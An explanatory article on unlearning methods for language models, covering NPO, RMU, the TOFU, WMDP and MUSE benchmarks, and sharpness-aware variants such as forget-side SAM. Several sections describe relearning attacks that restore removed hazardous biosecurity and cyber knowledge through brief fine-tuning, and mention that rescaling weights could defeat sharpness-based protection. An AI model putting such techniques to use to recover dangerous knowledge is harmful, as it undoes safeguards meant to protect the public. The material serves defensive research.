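# Sharpness-based and perturbation-based unlearning methods for language models, and how they are compared

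## How language models are made to forget and how forgetting is measured

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a chosen part of its training data. For a language model, that part may be one person's biography, a series of novels or the specialist literature on dangerous viruses. Developers usually train the model further until it no longer shows the unwanted knowledge, while trying to preserve its other abilities. One family of methods also shifts the weights or internal activations slightly at each training step, so that the forgetting survives later changes to the model or does less damage to its other abilities. Most of these methods build on a few ordinary unlearning losses, and researchers judge them mainly on the same three public benchmarks.

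### Why developers unlearn instead of retraining

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual reasons for making language models forget. Models can reproduce private details from their training text, and European and Californian privacy law lets people demand deletion of their data. Models can also reproduce passages of copyrighted books. A model with enough knowledge of biology might also help someone overcome an obstacle to building a weapon.

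In principle, the right way to make a model forget examples is to remove them (the forget set) from the training data and train a new model from scratch on the rest (the retain set), so that the new model learns nothing from the removed examples. But training a large model is very expensive, and deletion requests keep coming. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, point out that European law allows 30 days per request, so a developer who receives two requests 31 days apart cannot wait to handle them together and would need two full training runs.

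The retrained model is still useful as a standard for comparison. In a small experiment, researchers can fine-tune one copy of a model on the forget and retain sets and another on the retain set alone. The second copy shows how a model behaves without the knowledge. For hazardous knowledge they have no such copy, because nobody can list every document from which a model learned virology.

### The weighted objective

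Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the common form of the problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta \mid D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta \mid D_r)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ and $D_r$ for the forget and retain sets, $\ell_f$ for the forget loss and $\ell_r$ for the retain loss. Training minimizes the sum, so a low forget loss here means more forgetting. The opposite convention is also in use. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, give the name "forget loss" to the ordinary prediction loss on the forget text, and there a high value means more forgetting.

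The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how strongly the objective favors protecting the retain set over forgetting, with no protection at λ = 0. Zhang and colleagues varied this weight from 0 to 5 in one task and found that performance on other material rose throughout that range. Forgetting also improved up to a weight of about 2, then got worse. They guess that a moderate retain term preserves the model's sentence patterns, so it gives fluent wrong answers, as a retrained model would, instead of the gibberish it might otherwise produce.

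A λ that works well for one problem may not work well for another. The same researchers used a retain weight of 5 to forget half of a dataset and 12 to forget nine tenths of it.

### Four base losses

Gradient ascent, the oldest of the base losses, runs ordinary training backwards. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

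Minimizing this loss makes the forget answers less likely, but the logarithm has no lower limit, so training never converges. Zhang and colleagues show with a simple classifier that an example the model already gets wrong still produces a gradient of roughly constant size. In a language model, this leads to what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model's usefulness drops to zero after a brief improvement and it outputs gibberish.

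GradDiff (Gradient Difference) adds a retain term. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, give it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{GradDiff} = -L(D_f) + L(D_r)$$

where L is the average prediction loss per answer token. This is the weighted objective with λ = 1 and gradient ascent as the forget loss, and the forget part remains unbounded.

NPO (negative preference optimization) changes the forget part itself. Zhang and colleagues started from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and dropped the preferred answer. What remains is

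$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\log\big(1 + r^{\beta}\big)\Big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{ref}$ is the model before unlearning and β > 0 is a constant. At the start r = 1. As the forget answer becomes improbable r goes to 0, so $r^\beta$ goes to 0 and the loss approaches log 1 = 0, its floor. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

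which is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each example. The weight is 1 at the start and falls towards 0 along with r. With β = 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues used, an answer that has become $10^{10}$ times less likely still has a weight of 0.18, and one that has become $10^{20}$ times less likely has a weight of 0.02. Those factors sound extreme, but they refer to whole answers: twenty tokens, each ten times less likely than before, are enough for the second. Over the same stretch the loss falls from 13.9 to 0.2. As β approaches 0 the weight stays at 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. For logistic regression Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and only with its logarithm under NPO.

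With this brake, NPO acts less strongly on the targeted data than gradient ascent does, according to measurements in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025). NPO also still needs a retain term. When Lee and colleagues ran NPO alone on news articles, the score on retained articles fell from 55.2 to 0. With a retain loss added, it fell only to 40.5.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the model's internal activations and ignores its output probabilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick one layer, draw a random vector u with non-negative entries, and keep it fixed. Writing h(t) for the layer's activation at token t and $h_{ref}(t)$ for the original model's activation, their losses are

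$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h(t) - c\,u\rVert_2^2\Big], \qquad \ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h(t) - h_{ref}(t)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The forget loss is low, meaning more forgetting, when every token of hazardous text produces nearly the same meaningless activation, cu. The constant c makes that activation large, and Li and colleagues found that later layers process it poorly. The retain loss keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. Both losses are squared distances, so the forget loss, like NPO's, cannot fall below zero. The settings vary widely between models. Li and colleagues used c = 6.5 and a retain weight of 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, but c = 300 and a retain weight of 350 for the larger Yi-34B. *Improving LLM Unlearning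 Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a later variant, Adaptive RMU, that scales the target activation according to the size of the original activations.

### TOFU: invented authors

For the TOFU benchmark, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. A typical pair has a question about the genre an author mostly writes in and a full-sentence answer naming historical fiction. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 200 authors, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). Since the authors are fictitious, the model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data. The original experiments used Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, while Choi and colleagues mainly use the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models.

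Forget ROUGE measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer to a forget-set question. It is a recall score based on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, and a lower score means more forgetting. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on questions about these authors because answers tend to repeat the author's name and the wording of the question, so zero is the wrong target.

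Model utility measures how well the model retains the knowledge it should keep. It combines three measures on each of three question sets, which cover the other fictitious authors, real authors, and facts about the world. The measures are the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE, and a score based on the truth ratio, which compares the probability of wrong answers with that of a paraphrased correct one. Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, so one very low value greatly lowers the result. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an arithmetic mean of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

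The benchmark also has a stricter measure, forget quality, which is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with those of a model fine-tuned only on the retain set. A high p-value means the test found no significant difference between the two models. Choi and colleagues report Forget ROUGE as their forgetting score, which is easier to interpret but does not compare the unlearned model with one that never learned the facts.

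### WMDP: hazardous knowledge

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. A typical biology question is about a specialist fact on how a virus changes in laboratory culture, with four possible answers. The questions are used only for testing. For unlearning, Li and colleagues provide research papers and documents from code repositories on the hazardous topics as the forget set, and use general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They leave chemistry out of the unlearning experiments because they doubt that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

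The score is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct letter the highest value. A model without the knowledge should score 0.25, the same as guessing. Fan and colleagues report one minus this accuracy as "unlearning effectiveness", so chance level becomes 0.75. Utility is accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. In Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered biosecurity accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2%, but MMLU accuracy only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The MMLU average hides some losses on subjects close to the target. Accuracy on its virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance. The set-up has hardly changed since. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still tests on Zephyr-7B, along with Phi-1.5B, and uses the same kind of forget text, Wikipedia and MMLU.

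### MUSE: news and novels

MUSE uses real text. In its News part, the forget set is a collection of BBC articles published after the release of the base model, LLaMA-2 7B. One News item pairs an article about a politician's appointment to a party office with a question about which office it was. In its Books part, the forget set is the Harry Potter series, and the retain set comes from a fan encyclopedia about the series. The base model for Books is ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data did not include the novels.

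VerbMem measures recitation by giving the model the opening of a forget-set passage and using ROUGE to compare its continuation with the true one. KnowMem uses ROUGE to score the model's answers to questions about the content. On the forget set, lower scores on both mean more forgetting. KnowMem on the retain set serves as the utility score, where higher is better. A method can lower VerbMem much more than KnowMem. On News, NPO with a retain loss cut VerbMem from 58.4 to 1.2 but KnowMem only from 63.9 to 54.6. The model no longer recited the articles but could still answer most of the questions about them that it could answer before.

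PrivLeak measures whether an outsider can tell that the forget set was ever in the training data. The outsider runs a membership test, which exploits the fact that models find text from their training data less surprising than new text. AUC, the test's score, is about 0.5 when it cannot separate forget text from text the model never saw. Then

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}(\text{unlearned}) - \text{AUC}(\text{retrained})}{\text{AUC}(\text{retrained})}$$

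The ideal score is zero. A negative score means that traces of training remain, while a positive one means that the model assigns the forget text abnormally low probability, which can also reveal that it was trained on that text. On News, the AUC is close to 0 for the original model and 0.47 for the retrained one, so the original model scores about −100%.

Lee and colleagues' results for plain gradient ascent on News show why these metrics should be read together. VerbMem and KnowMem were both 0, and PrivLeak was 5.2%, just outside the ±5% range that they count as a pass. But utility was also 0, which means the model had stopped working.

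The table gives the scores before unlearning next to those of a model without the knowledge, where researchers have one.

| Measure | Model | Before unlearning | Without the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, ROUGE on author questions | Llama-2-7B | 0.98 | 0.36 (before fine-tuning) |
| WMDP biosecurity accuracy | Zephyr-7B | 0.64 | 0.25 (chance) |
| MUSE News, VerbMem | LLaMA-2 7B | 58.4 | 20.8 |
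| MUSE News, KnowMem | LLaMA-2 7B | 63.9 | 33.1 |
| MUSE Books, VerbMem | ICLM-7B | 99.8 | 14.3 |
| MUSE Books, KnowMem | ICLM-7B | 59.4 | 28.9 |

### Relearning attacks

All these scores describe the model as the developer leaves it. Someone who can train the model further may get the knowledge back, and researchers call a brief attempt to do so a relearning attack. Fan and colleagues define it as

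$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell_{relearn}(\theta_u + \delta \mid D_f')$$

where $\theta_u$ are the weights after unlearning, δ is the change that the attacker makes to them, and $D_f'$ is a small part of the forget set. The relearning loss can be the ordinary training loss on that text or the forget loss with its sign reversed. Fan and colleagues removed biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B with NPO and then fine-tuned it for a single pass over 20, 40 or 60 forget examples. That was enough to bring back harmful answers like those of the original model. Since the attack is a change in the weights, an obvious defence is to look for weights whose neighbours have also forgotten, and this is where sharpness, a measure of how fast a loss rises nearby, comes in.

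Low accuracy after unlearning and low accuracy after later fine-tuning are therefore separate results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports them in separate columns. In its attack, the model is retrained on some of the forgotten facts and tested on the rest. RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to chance. The attack raised it to 54.6%, reversing about nine tenths of the drop.

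An unlearned model can pass other robustness tests and still regain the knowledge through fine-tuning. Li and colleagues could not recover the knowledge from RMU models by applying a simple classifier to their internal activations. An automated search for adversarial prompts also failed after 2,500 steps, on questions where it succeeded against the original model within 50. Yet when they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget text, its performance returned. They regard this as outside their threat model, because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before it serves the model. For weights that anyone can download, accuracy after fine-tuning is more relevant.

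### What a baseline is for

A baseline is a method that researchers run alongside their own, on the same model, data and tests, to find out what their change contributes. For an add-on to NPO, the first baseline should be NPO alone, because otherwise researchers can't separate the add-on's effect from that of the base loss. Competing add-ons come next. For example, Choi and colleagues compare their method with Fan and colleagues' method, which applies sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to the forget loss, and with Tang and Khanna's Sharp Min–Max.

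Each run gives one combination of forgetting and utility, which depends on λ, the learning rate and when training stops. Zhang and colleagues plot every method at the epoch where its forget quality peaks, so their plots leave out the later collapse of gradient ascent. Lee and colleagues stop training when utility drops below that of the retrained model, or after ten epochs if it doesn't. Even careful tuning may not make a comparison fair. Li and colleagues tried several settings for SCRUB, an older method from image classification, and still suspected that it did badly on WMDP partly because it needs most of the relevant training data, which the benchmark does not supply.

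## Sharpness and the perturbations used to reduce it

Fan and colleagues' forget-side SAM and Tang and Khanna's Sharp Min–Max both change how steeply a loss rises around the model's weights. Researchers first used this idea to train image classifiers that make fewer mistakes on new images, and much of the evidence about how it works still comes from those models.

### Worst-case and average sharpness

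Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, define the sharpness of a loss ℓ at weights θ as the largest rise that a weight change δ of length at most ρ can produce:

$$S_\rho(\theta) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \rho}\; \ell(\theta+\delta) - \ell(\theta)$$

The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all weights, and the perturbation radius ρ is the maximum length allowed. When a lower forget loss means more forgetting, sharpness is the most forgetting that a perturbation within this radius can undo.

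The losses ½·100·x² and ½·1·x² each depend on a single weight x. Both have their minimum at x = 0, with curvatures (second derivatives) of 100 and 1. Moving the weight from 0 to 0.1 raises the first loss by 0.5 and the second by 0.005.

A model with d weights has a curvature in each of d perpendicular directions. Formally these are the eigenvalues $\kappa_1 \ge \dots \ge \kappa_d$ of the Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small change δ raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. For changes of length ρ, Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, give the approximations

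$$\text{worst case: } \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\kappa_1 \qquad\qquad \text{random direction, on average: } \frac{\rho^2}{2d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\kappa_i$$

The worst-case change lies entirely along the steepest direction, while a random one is spread over all d dimensions. If the two example losses are combined into ½(100x² + y²), moving 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5 in the worst case and by about 0.25 on average.

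With more weights, the two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model with 1,000 weights has a curvature of 100 in a single direction and 0 in all the others, and another model of the same size has a curvature of 1 in every direction. For a move of 0.1, the worst case is 0.5 for the first model and 0.005 for the second, so the first is a hundred times sharper by that measure. The random average is 0.0005 for the first and 0.005 for the second, which makes the first ten times flatter.

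### Deriving SAM

Foret and colleagues wanted low loss on data outside the training set. They proved that, under some conditions, the highest training loss within distance ρ of the weights, plus a term that depends on the size of the weights, is an upper limit on the loss on new data. That suggested minimizing the highest loss nearby instead of the loss at θ itself:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\; \ell(\theta+\delta)$$

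Finding the inner maximum exactly would mean searching a ball with as many dimensions as the model has weights. SAM replaces the loss inside the ball with a straight-line approximation, $\ell(\theta+\delta)\approx\ell(\theta)+\delta^\top\nabla\ell(\theta)$. Only the second term depends on δ, and it is largest when δ points along the gradient and uses the whole radius:

$$\hat\delta = \rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta)\rVert_2}$$

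SAM then computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones, with learning rate η:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta+\hat\delta)$$

Each SAM step therefore needs two gradients, one to find the perturbation and one for the update, and the second can't be computed until the first is finished. That doubles the training time. To keep the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues ran ordinary training for up to twice as many epochs. SAM still cut one classifier's error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 2.2% to 1.6%.

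Because $\hat\delta$ depends on θ, the exact derivative contains second-order terms, which SAM drops from its update to save computation. In a test on CIFAR-10, keeping them increased the test error, for reasons that Foret and colleagues call unclear. SAM's single step towards the maximum is also a rough approximation late in training. When they used five smaller steps instead, the perturbation raised training error by 2.26 at the end of training, compared with 0.17 for one step, but test error was 2.77% in both cases.

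In the one-weight examples, suppose that x = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1. The ordinary gradients are 5 for the steep loss and 0.05 for the shallow one. SAM evaluates both at 0.15 and gets 15 and 0.15. This increases the gradient pushing the weight towards the minimum by 10 in the steep case but only 0.1 in the shallow one.

Putting $\hat\delta$ back into the straight-line approximation gives the form in which Fan and colleagues connect SAM with other smoothing techniques:

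$$\ell^{SAM}(\theta) \approx \ell(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta)\rVert_2$$

For the steep loss at x = 0.05, this gives 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625, but the true value at the shifted point is 1.125. The difference of 0.5 equals the sharpness at the minimum.

### Why SAM can lower curvature

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the penalty in this approximation vanishes and SAM's formula for $\hat\delta$ divides by zero. The approximation therefore does not by itself explain why SAM should prefer flat minima to sharp ones. Wen and colleagues explained this by analyzing SAM's updates close to a minimum. On a quadratic loss with curvature κ, SAM ends up jumping from one side of the minimum to the other, landing each time at a distance of ηρκ/(2 − ηκ) from it, which is 0.033 for κ = 100, ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.005.

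For losses with a connected set of equally good minima, they proved that SAM first descends to this set and then drifts along it towards points where the largest curvature is lower. During the drift, the gradient lines up with the direction of largest curvature, so a perturbation along the gradient is close to the worst one. This holds for small ρ and η and for gradients computed on the whole training set. If each step uses a single example, SAM lowers the sum of the curvatures instead. The proofs don't cover batches of intermediate size, which developers normally use.

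Measurements of how much SAM flattens image classifiers vary, so its effect on a particular model needs to be measured. Foret and colleagues found a largest curvature of about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) reports a smaller reduction, from 366 to 201, for a different network and dataset. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that in a six-layer network, SAM's perturbation lined up poorly with the steepest direction throughout training, and SAM did not lower the largest curvature efficiently.

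Unlearning is even further from the conditions of these proofs. GradDiff's forget loss has no minimum, and Fan and colleagues stop NPO after 125 steps on WMDP, so the gradient of the forget loss may be well above zero when training ends. At their usual radius of 0.01, if the curvature along the gradient is 100, the gradient term in the sharpness is larger than the curvature term whenever the gradient's norm is above 0.5. SAM may then work mainly by moving the model towards weights where the forget loss has a small gradient, and less by lowering curvature.

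### Four other ways to smooth a loss

Fan and colleagues also try four alternatives to SAM, all of which act on the weights (another family perturbs activations).

Randomized smoothing replaces the worst perturbation with an average over random noise:

$$\ell^{RS}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\ell(\theta+\delta)\big]$$

At each step the developer draws random noise for every weight, computes the gradient at the noisy weights and applies it to the original ones. One draw requires one gradient computation, as in ordinary training. Fan and colleagues use three draws. Near a minimum, noise with standard deviation σ adds about ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures to the expected loss.

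Li, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, compared SAM with random noise on ImageNet, a large image collection. SAM reached 77.15% accuracy, and random noise reached 76.77% with half the computation. Adding the ordinary gradient to the noisy one at each step raised accuracy to 77.82%. This needs as much computation as SAM, but the two gradients can be computed in parallel, so it takes half the time.

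A gradient penalty makes the approximation of SAM into the training objective:

$$\ell^{GP}(\theta) = \ell(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta)\rVert_2$$

The derivative of the penalty is ρHv, where v is the gradient scaled to length 1. For 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, but standard software can compute the product Hv without ever forming H. Each step then costs a gradient plus this product. Another option is to estimate Hv from two gradients taken a distance ρ apart. The full derivative then becomes

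$$\nabla\ell(\theta) + \rho\cdot\frac{\nabla\ell(\theta+\rho v)-\nabla\ell(\theta)}{\rho} = \nabla\ell(\theta+\rho v)$$

which is SAM's update again. In practice the two can still be far apart. Fan and colleagues searched for SAM's radius between 0.001 and 0.1 but for the weight of the gradient penalty between 1 and 10, which makes it a much stronger penalty than the one SAM implies.

Curvature regularization penalizes the change in the gradient over a short distance μ:

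$$\ell^{CR}(\theta) = \ell(\theta)+\gamma\,\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta+\mu v)-\nabla\ell(\theta)\rVert_2$$

This is a finite-difference estimate of curvature, but only in the direction of the gradient. For the one-weight losses and μ = 0.1, the change is 10 in the steep case and 0.1 in the shallow one, however close the weight is to the minimum, whereas the gradient penalty approaches zero there. Calculating the curvature penalty takes two gradients, and minimizing it exactly requires differentiating through both, which takes more compute than SAM.

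Weight averaging leaves the loss alone. It keeps a running mean of the weights that training passes through, where n is the number of checkpoints already in the mean:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \frac{n\,\bar\theta+\theta_t}{n+1}$$

Weight averaging adds little overhead beyond the memory for a second copy of the weights. If training jumps between +0.033 and −0.033, as SAM does in the steep example, the average lies at the minimum. Averaging doesn't change the curvature there, although Foret and colleagues mention earlier work in which it led to flatter minima. In their WMDP runs, Fan and colleagues start averaging at step 100 of 125 and add a checkpoint every five steps, so the mean covers at most six checkpoints. Their definition takes θₜ from the SAM problem, so it is unclear whether these runs also used SAM's perturbation.

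The table shows what each technique adds to the two one-weight losses at the minimum, or just beside it where the formula needs a nonzero gradient. Here ρ, σ and μ are all 0.1.

| Technique | Added at curvature 100 | Added at curvature 1 | Gradients and other work per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (exact maximum) | 0.5 | 0.005 | two gradients, one after the other |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.5 | 0.005 | one gradient per noise draw |
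| Gradient penalty | about 0 | about 0 | one gradient and one product Hv |
| Curvature regularization | 10γ | 0.1γ | two gradients, plus differentiating through them |
| Weight averaging | 0 | 0 | one gradient, plus a second copy of the weights |

### Equal settings, unequal perturbations

SAM and randomized smoothing agree in the table only because each loss has a single weight. In a large model the same number means very different things for the two. SAM's ρ is the length of the whole weight change, whereas σ is the typical change in each weight. Independent noise of size σ in d weights has a length of about σ√d, so for a model with 7 billion weights and σ = 0.01 it is

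$$0.01\times\sqrt{7\times10^{9}}\approx 837$$

A SAM perturbation with ρ = 0.01 is about 84,000 times shorter.

This affects how to read comparisons of the two techniques. Fan and colleagues call the setting ρ for both and give one search range, 0.001 to 0.1. If ρ is σ, as in their formula for randomized smoothing, the noise had a length of between 84 and 8,367. If ρ is the noise's total length, a setting of 0.01 changed each weight by only about 0.0000001, which probably had little effect.

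Comparing SAM's perturbation with a random one of the same length is no fairer, because a random change of that length barely raises the loss. Foret and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10, and SAM produced the more accurate classifier. On a trained image classifier, Li, Tao and colleagues found that random noise needed roughly a hundred times SAM's radius to raise the loss by a similar amount. SAM's perturbations are tiny compared with the weights. *Efficient Generalization Improvement Guided by Random Weight Perturbation* (2022) gives a usual radius of 0.05 or 0.10 for a network whose weight vector has a length of about 80.

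Matching the rise in loss makes more sense. Near a minimum, SAM's perturbation raises the loss by up to ½ρ²κ₁, and random noise raises it by about ½σ²Σκᵢ. If no curvature is negative, Σκᵢ is at least as large as κ₁, so with σ = ρ the noise raises the loss at least as much as SAM does. But these formulas hold only for small perturbations, and one of length 837 may be far outside their range, so researchers would need to measure the rise on the model.

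Even a matched comparison at one setting could mislead, because the better technique can depend on the size of the disturbance. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with SAM or with random noise, then added noise to the finished weights. SAM gave the best accuracy when the added noise was small but did poorly when it was large, because SAM then needed large perturbations during training, which made the gradients vanish. The best training noise was larger than the test noise. With test noise of 0.05, accuracy was 56.2% after training without noise, 70.4% after training with noise of 0.05, and 71.0% with 0.06.

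### Rescaling changes sharpness but not outputs

Sharpness also depends on which weights a network uses to compute a given function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed this for networks with rectified units, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α can change the sharpness, but every output stays the same because the two changes cancel.

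The smallest example is a network with one weight in each of two layers, which multiplies positive inputs by w₁w₂. If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit it perfectly and give the same output for any input. At (1, 1), the largest curvature is 2, and the worst move of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.01. At (10, 0.1), the largest curvature is about 100, and a move of the same length can raise the loss by 0.5, because adding 0.1 to the second weight doubles the output.

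Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make the largest curvature of such a network arbitrarily large. Sharpness within a fixed radius ρ has the same weakness. If one layer is shrunk until its norm is below ρ and the next is enlarged to compensate, a permitted perturbation can set every weight in the shrunken layer to zero, so that the network gives the same output for every input.

The rescaling argument was aimed at the claim that flat minima do better on new data, and it is strong against that claim because two networks with identical outputs do equally well. Sharpness does matter somewhat for relearning, because an attacker changes the weights, and the same fine-tuning step can affect the weight pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) differently even though their products are equal. But an attacker who has the weights can also rescale them before fine-tuning, so a model that resists relearning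 only because of its scaling could lose that protection with very little effort.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, answer the objection by measuring each change relative to the size of the weight. Let $T_\theta$ be the diagonal matrix with the absolute values of the weights. Adaptive sharpness is

$$\max_{\lVert T_\theta^{-1}\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\;\ell(\theta+\delta)-\ell(\theta)$$

With ρ = 0.1, each weight may now change by at most 10% of its own size. At (10, 0.1) this allows a change of up to 1 in the first weight but only 0.01 in the second, and the sharpness is about 0.01, as at (1, 1). The general proof follows the same reasoning: rescaling the weights rescales the permitted changes by the same factors, so the set of reachable losses stays the same. Repeating SAM's derivation with this constraint gives the perturbation

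$$\hat\delta=\rho\,\frac{T_\theta^2\,\nabla\ell(\theta)}{\lVert T_\theta\nabla\ell(\theta)\rVert_2}$$

which still takes two gradients per step. In practice Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to the entries of $T_\theta$ for stability, at some cost to the exact invariance. They also tested the measure on image classifiers trained with different settings. Its rank correlation with the generalization gap, the difference between the loss on new data and on training data, was 0.636, against 0.174 for ordinary sharpness.

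Adaptive sharpness doesn't correct for every change that leaves a model's behaviour intact. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) confirms that layer rescaling doesn't affect it in modern image networks, including transformers. But once a classifier gets every training example right, making its outputs larger still drives the measure towards zero.

The weights of a transformer language model can also be changed in ways other than rescaling without affecting its output. In each attention head, multiplying the value matrix by any invertible matrix and the output matrix by its inverse leaves the head's computation unchanged (*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, 2025). This can mix weights together. For example, a rotation can turn the pair (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). Under adaptive sharpness, the zero in the first pair cannot change but both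 weights in the second can, so two models that behave identically can have different adaptive sharpness.

A fuller solution is to treat all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point and measure sharpness between such points. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) does this for small networks, and *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that transformers need it too. Forget-side SAM measures perturbations by plain Euclidean length, so the same radius can test one copy of a model much more severely than a rescaled copy with identical outputs.

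## Making the forget loss flat

An attacker who fine-tunes an unlearned model moves its weights away from where the developer left them. Forget-side SAM, which Fan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, trains the model to keep forgetting even after the most damaging small move of this kind. It applies SAM's inner maximum to the forget loss alone:

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta\mid D_f)\Big]+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta\mid D_r)$$

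Here, a lower forget loss means more forgetting, so δ is the weight change within the radius ρ that undoes the most forgetting. Training lowers the forget loss with that change applied. The retain loss is computed without a perturbation because a relearning attacker wants to recover the removed knowledge and has no reason to damage the rest.

### One training step

Each step of the algorithm works as follows:

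1. Take a batch of forget text and compute the gradient of the forget loss at the current weights, $g=\nabla\ell_f(\theta)$.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ along that gradient, by $\hat\delta=\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert_2$. This raises the forget loss, so it undoes some forgetting.
3. Compute the forget gradient again at the shifted weights, then put the weights back.
4. Take a batch of retain text and compute the retain gradient at the original weights.
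5. Add the two gradients and update the original weights:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\big[\nabla\ell_f(\theta+\hat\delta)+\lambda\,\nabla\ell_r(\theta)\big]$$

Forget-side SAM computes three gradients per step, two on forget text and one on retain text. The base method computes one of each, so forget-side SAM takes about 50% more compute if the batches are the same size.

With NPO as the base loss, the shift in step 2 is a small relearning attack. NPO's gradient for a single example is the gradient of the answer's log-probability times a positive weight. Scaling the gradient to length ρ cancels that weight, so the shift has the same direction as an ordinary fine-tuning step on the forgotten answer. In a batch of several examples, those the model has forgotten least have the largest weights.

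The shift also partly reverses NPO's reduction of the weight on improbable answers, because step 3 measures the probability after the miniature attack. With β = 0.1, an answer that unlearning has made 10²⁰ times less likely has a weight of 0.020. If the shift makes the answer about 150 times more likely, the weight rises to 0.032, so an answer that comes back easily continues to receive a larger push.

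Adding SAM also changes the balance between forgetting and retaining, even when λ stays the same. Suppose a model has one weight x, with a forget loss of 50x² and a retain loss of 10(x − 0.25)². Forgetting is best at x = 0 and retention at x = 0.25. With λ = 1, ordinary training settles at x = 0.042, where the two gradients (4.2 and −4.2) cancel. With ρ = 0.1, forget-side SAM computes the forget gradient at 0.142 instead, where it is 14.2. The retain gradient is still −4.2, so x keeps moving towards zero and then hovers around it.

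| | Ordinary training | Forget-side SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Final x | 0.042 | about 0 |
| Forget loss | 0.09 | about 0 |
| Highest forget loss within 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Retain loss | 0.43 | 0.63 |

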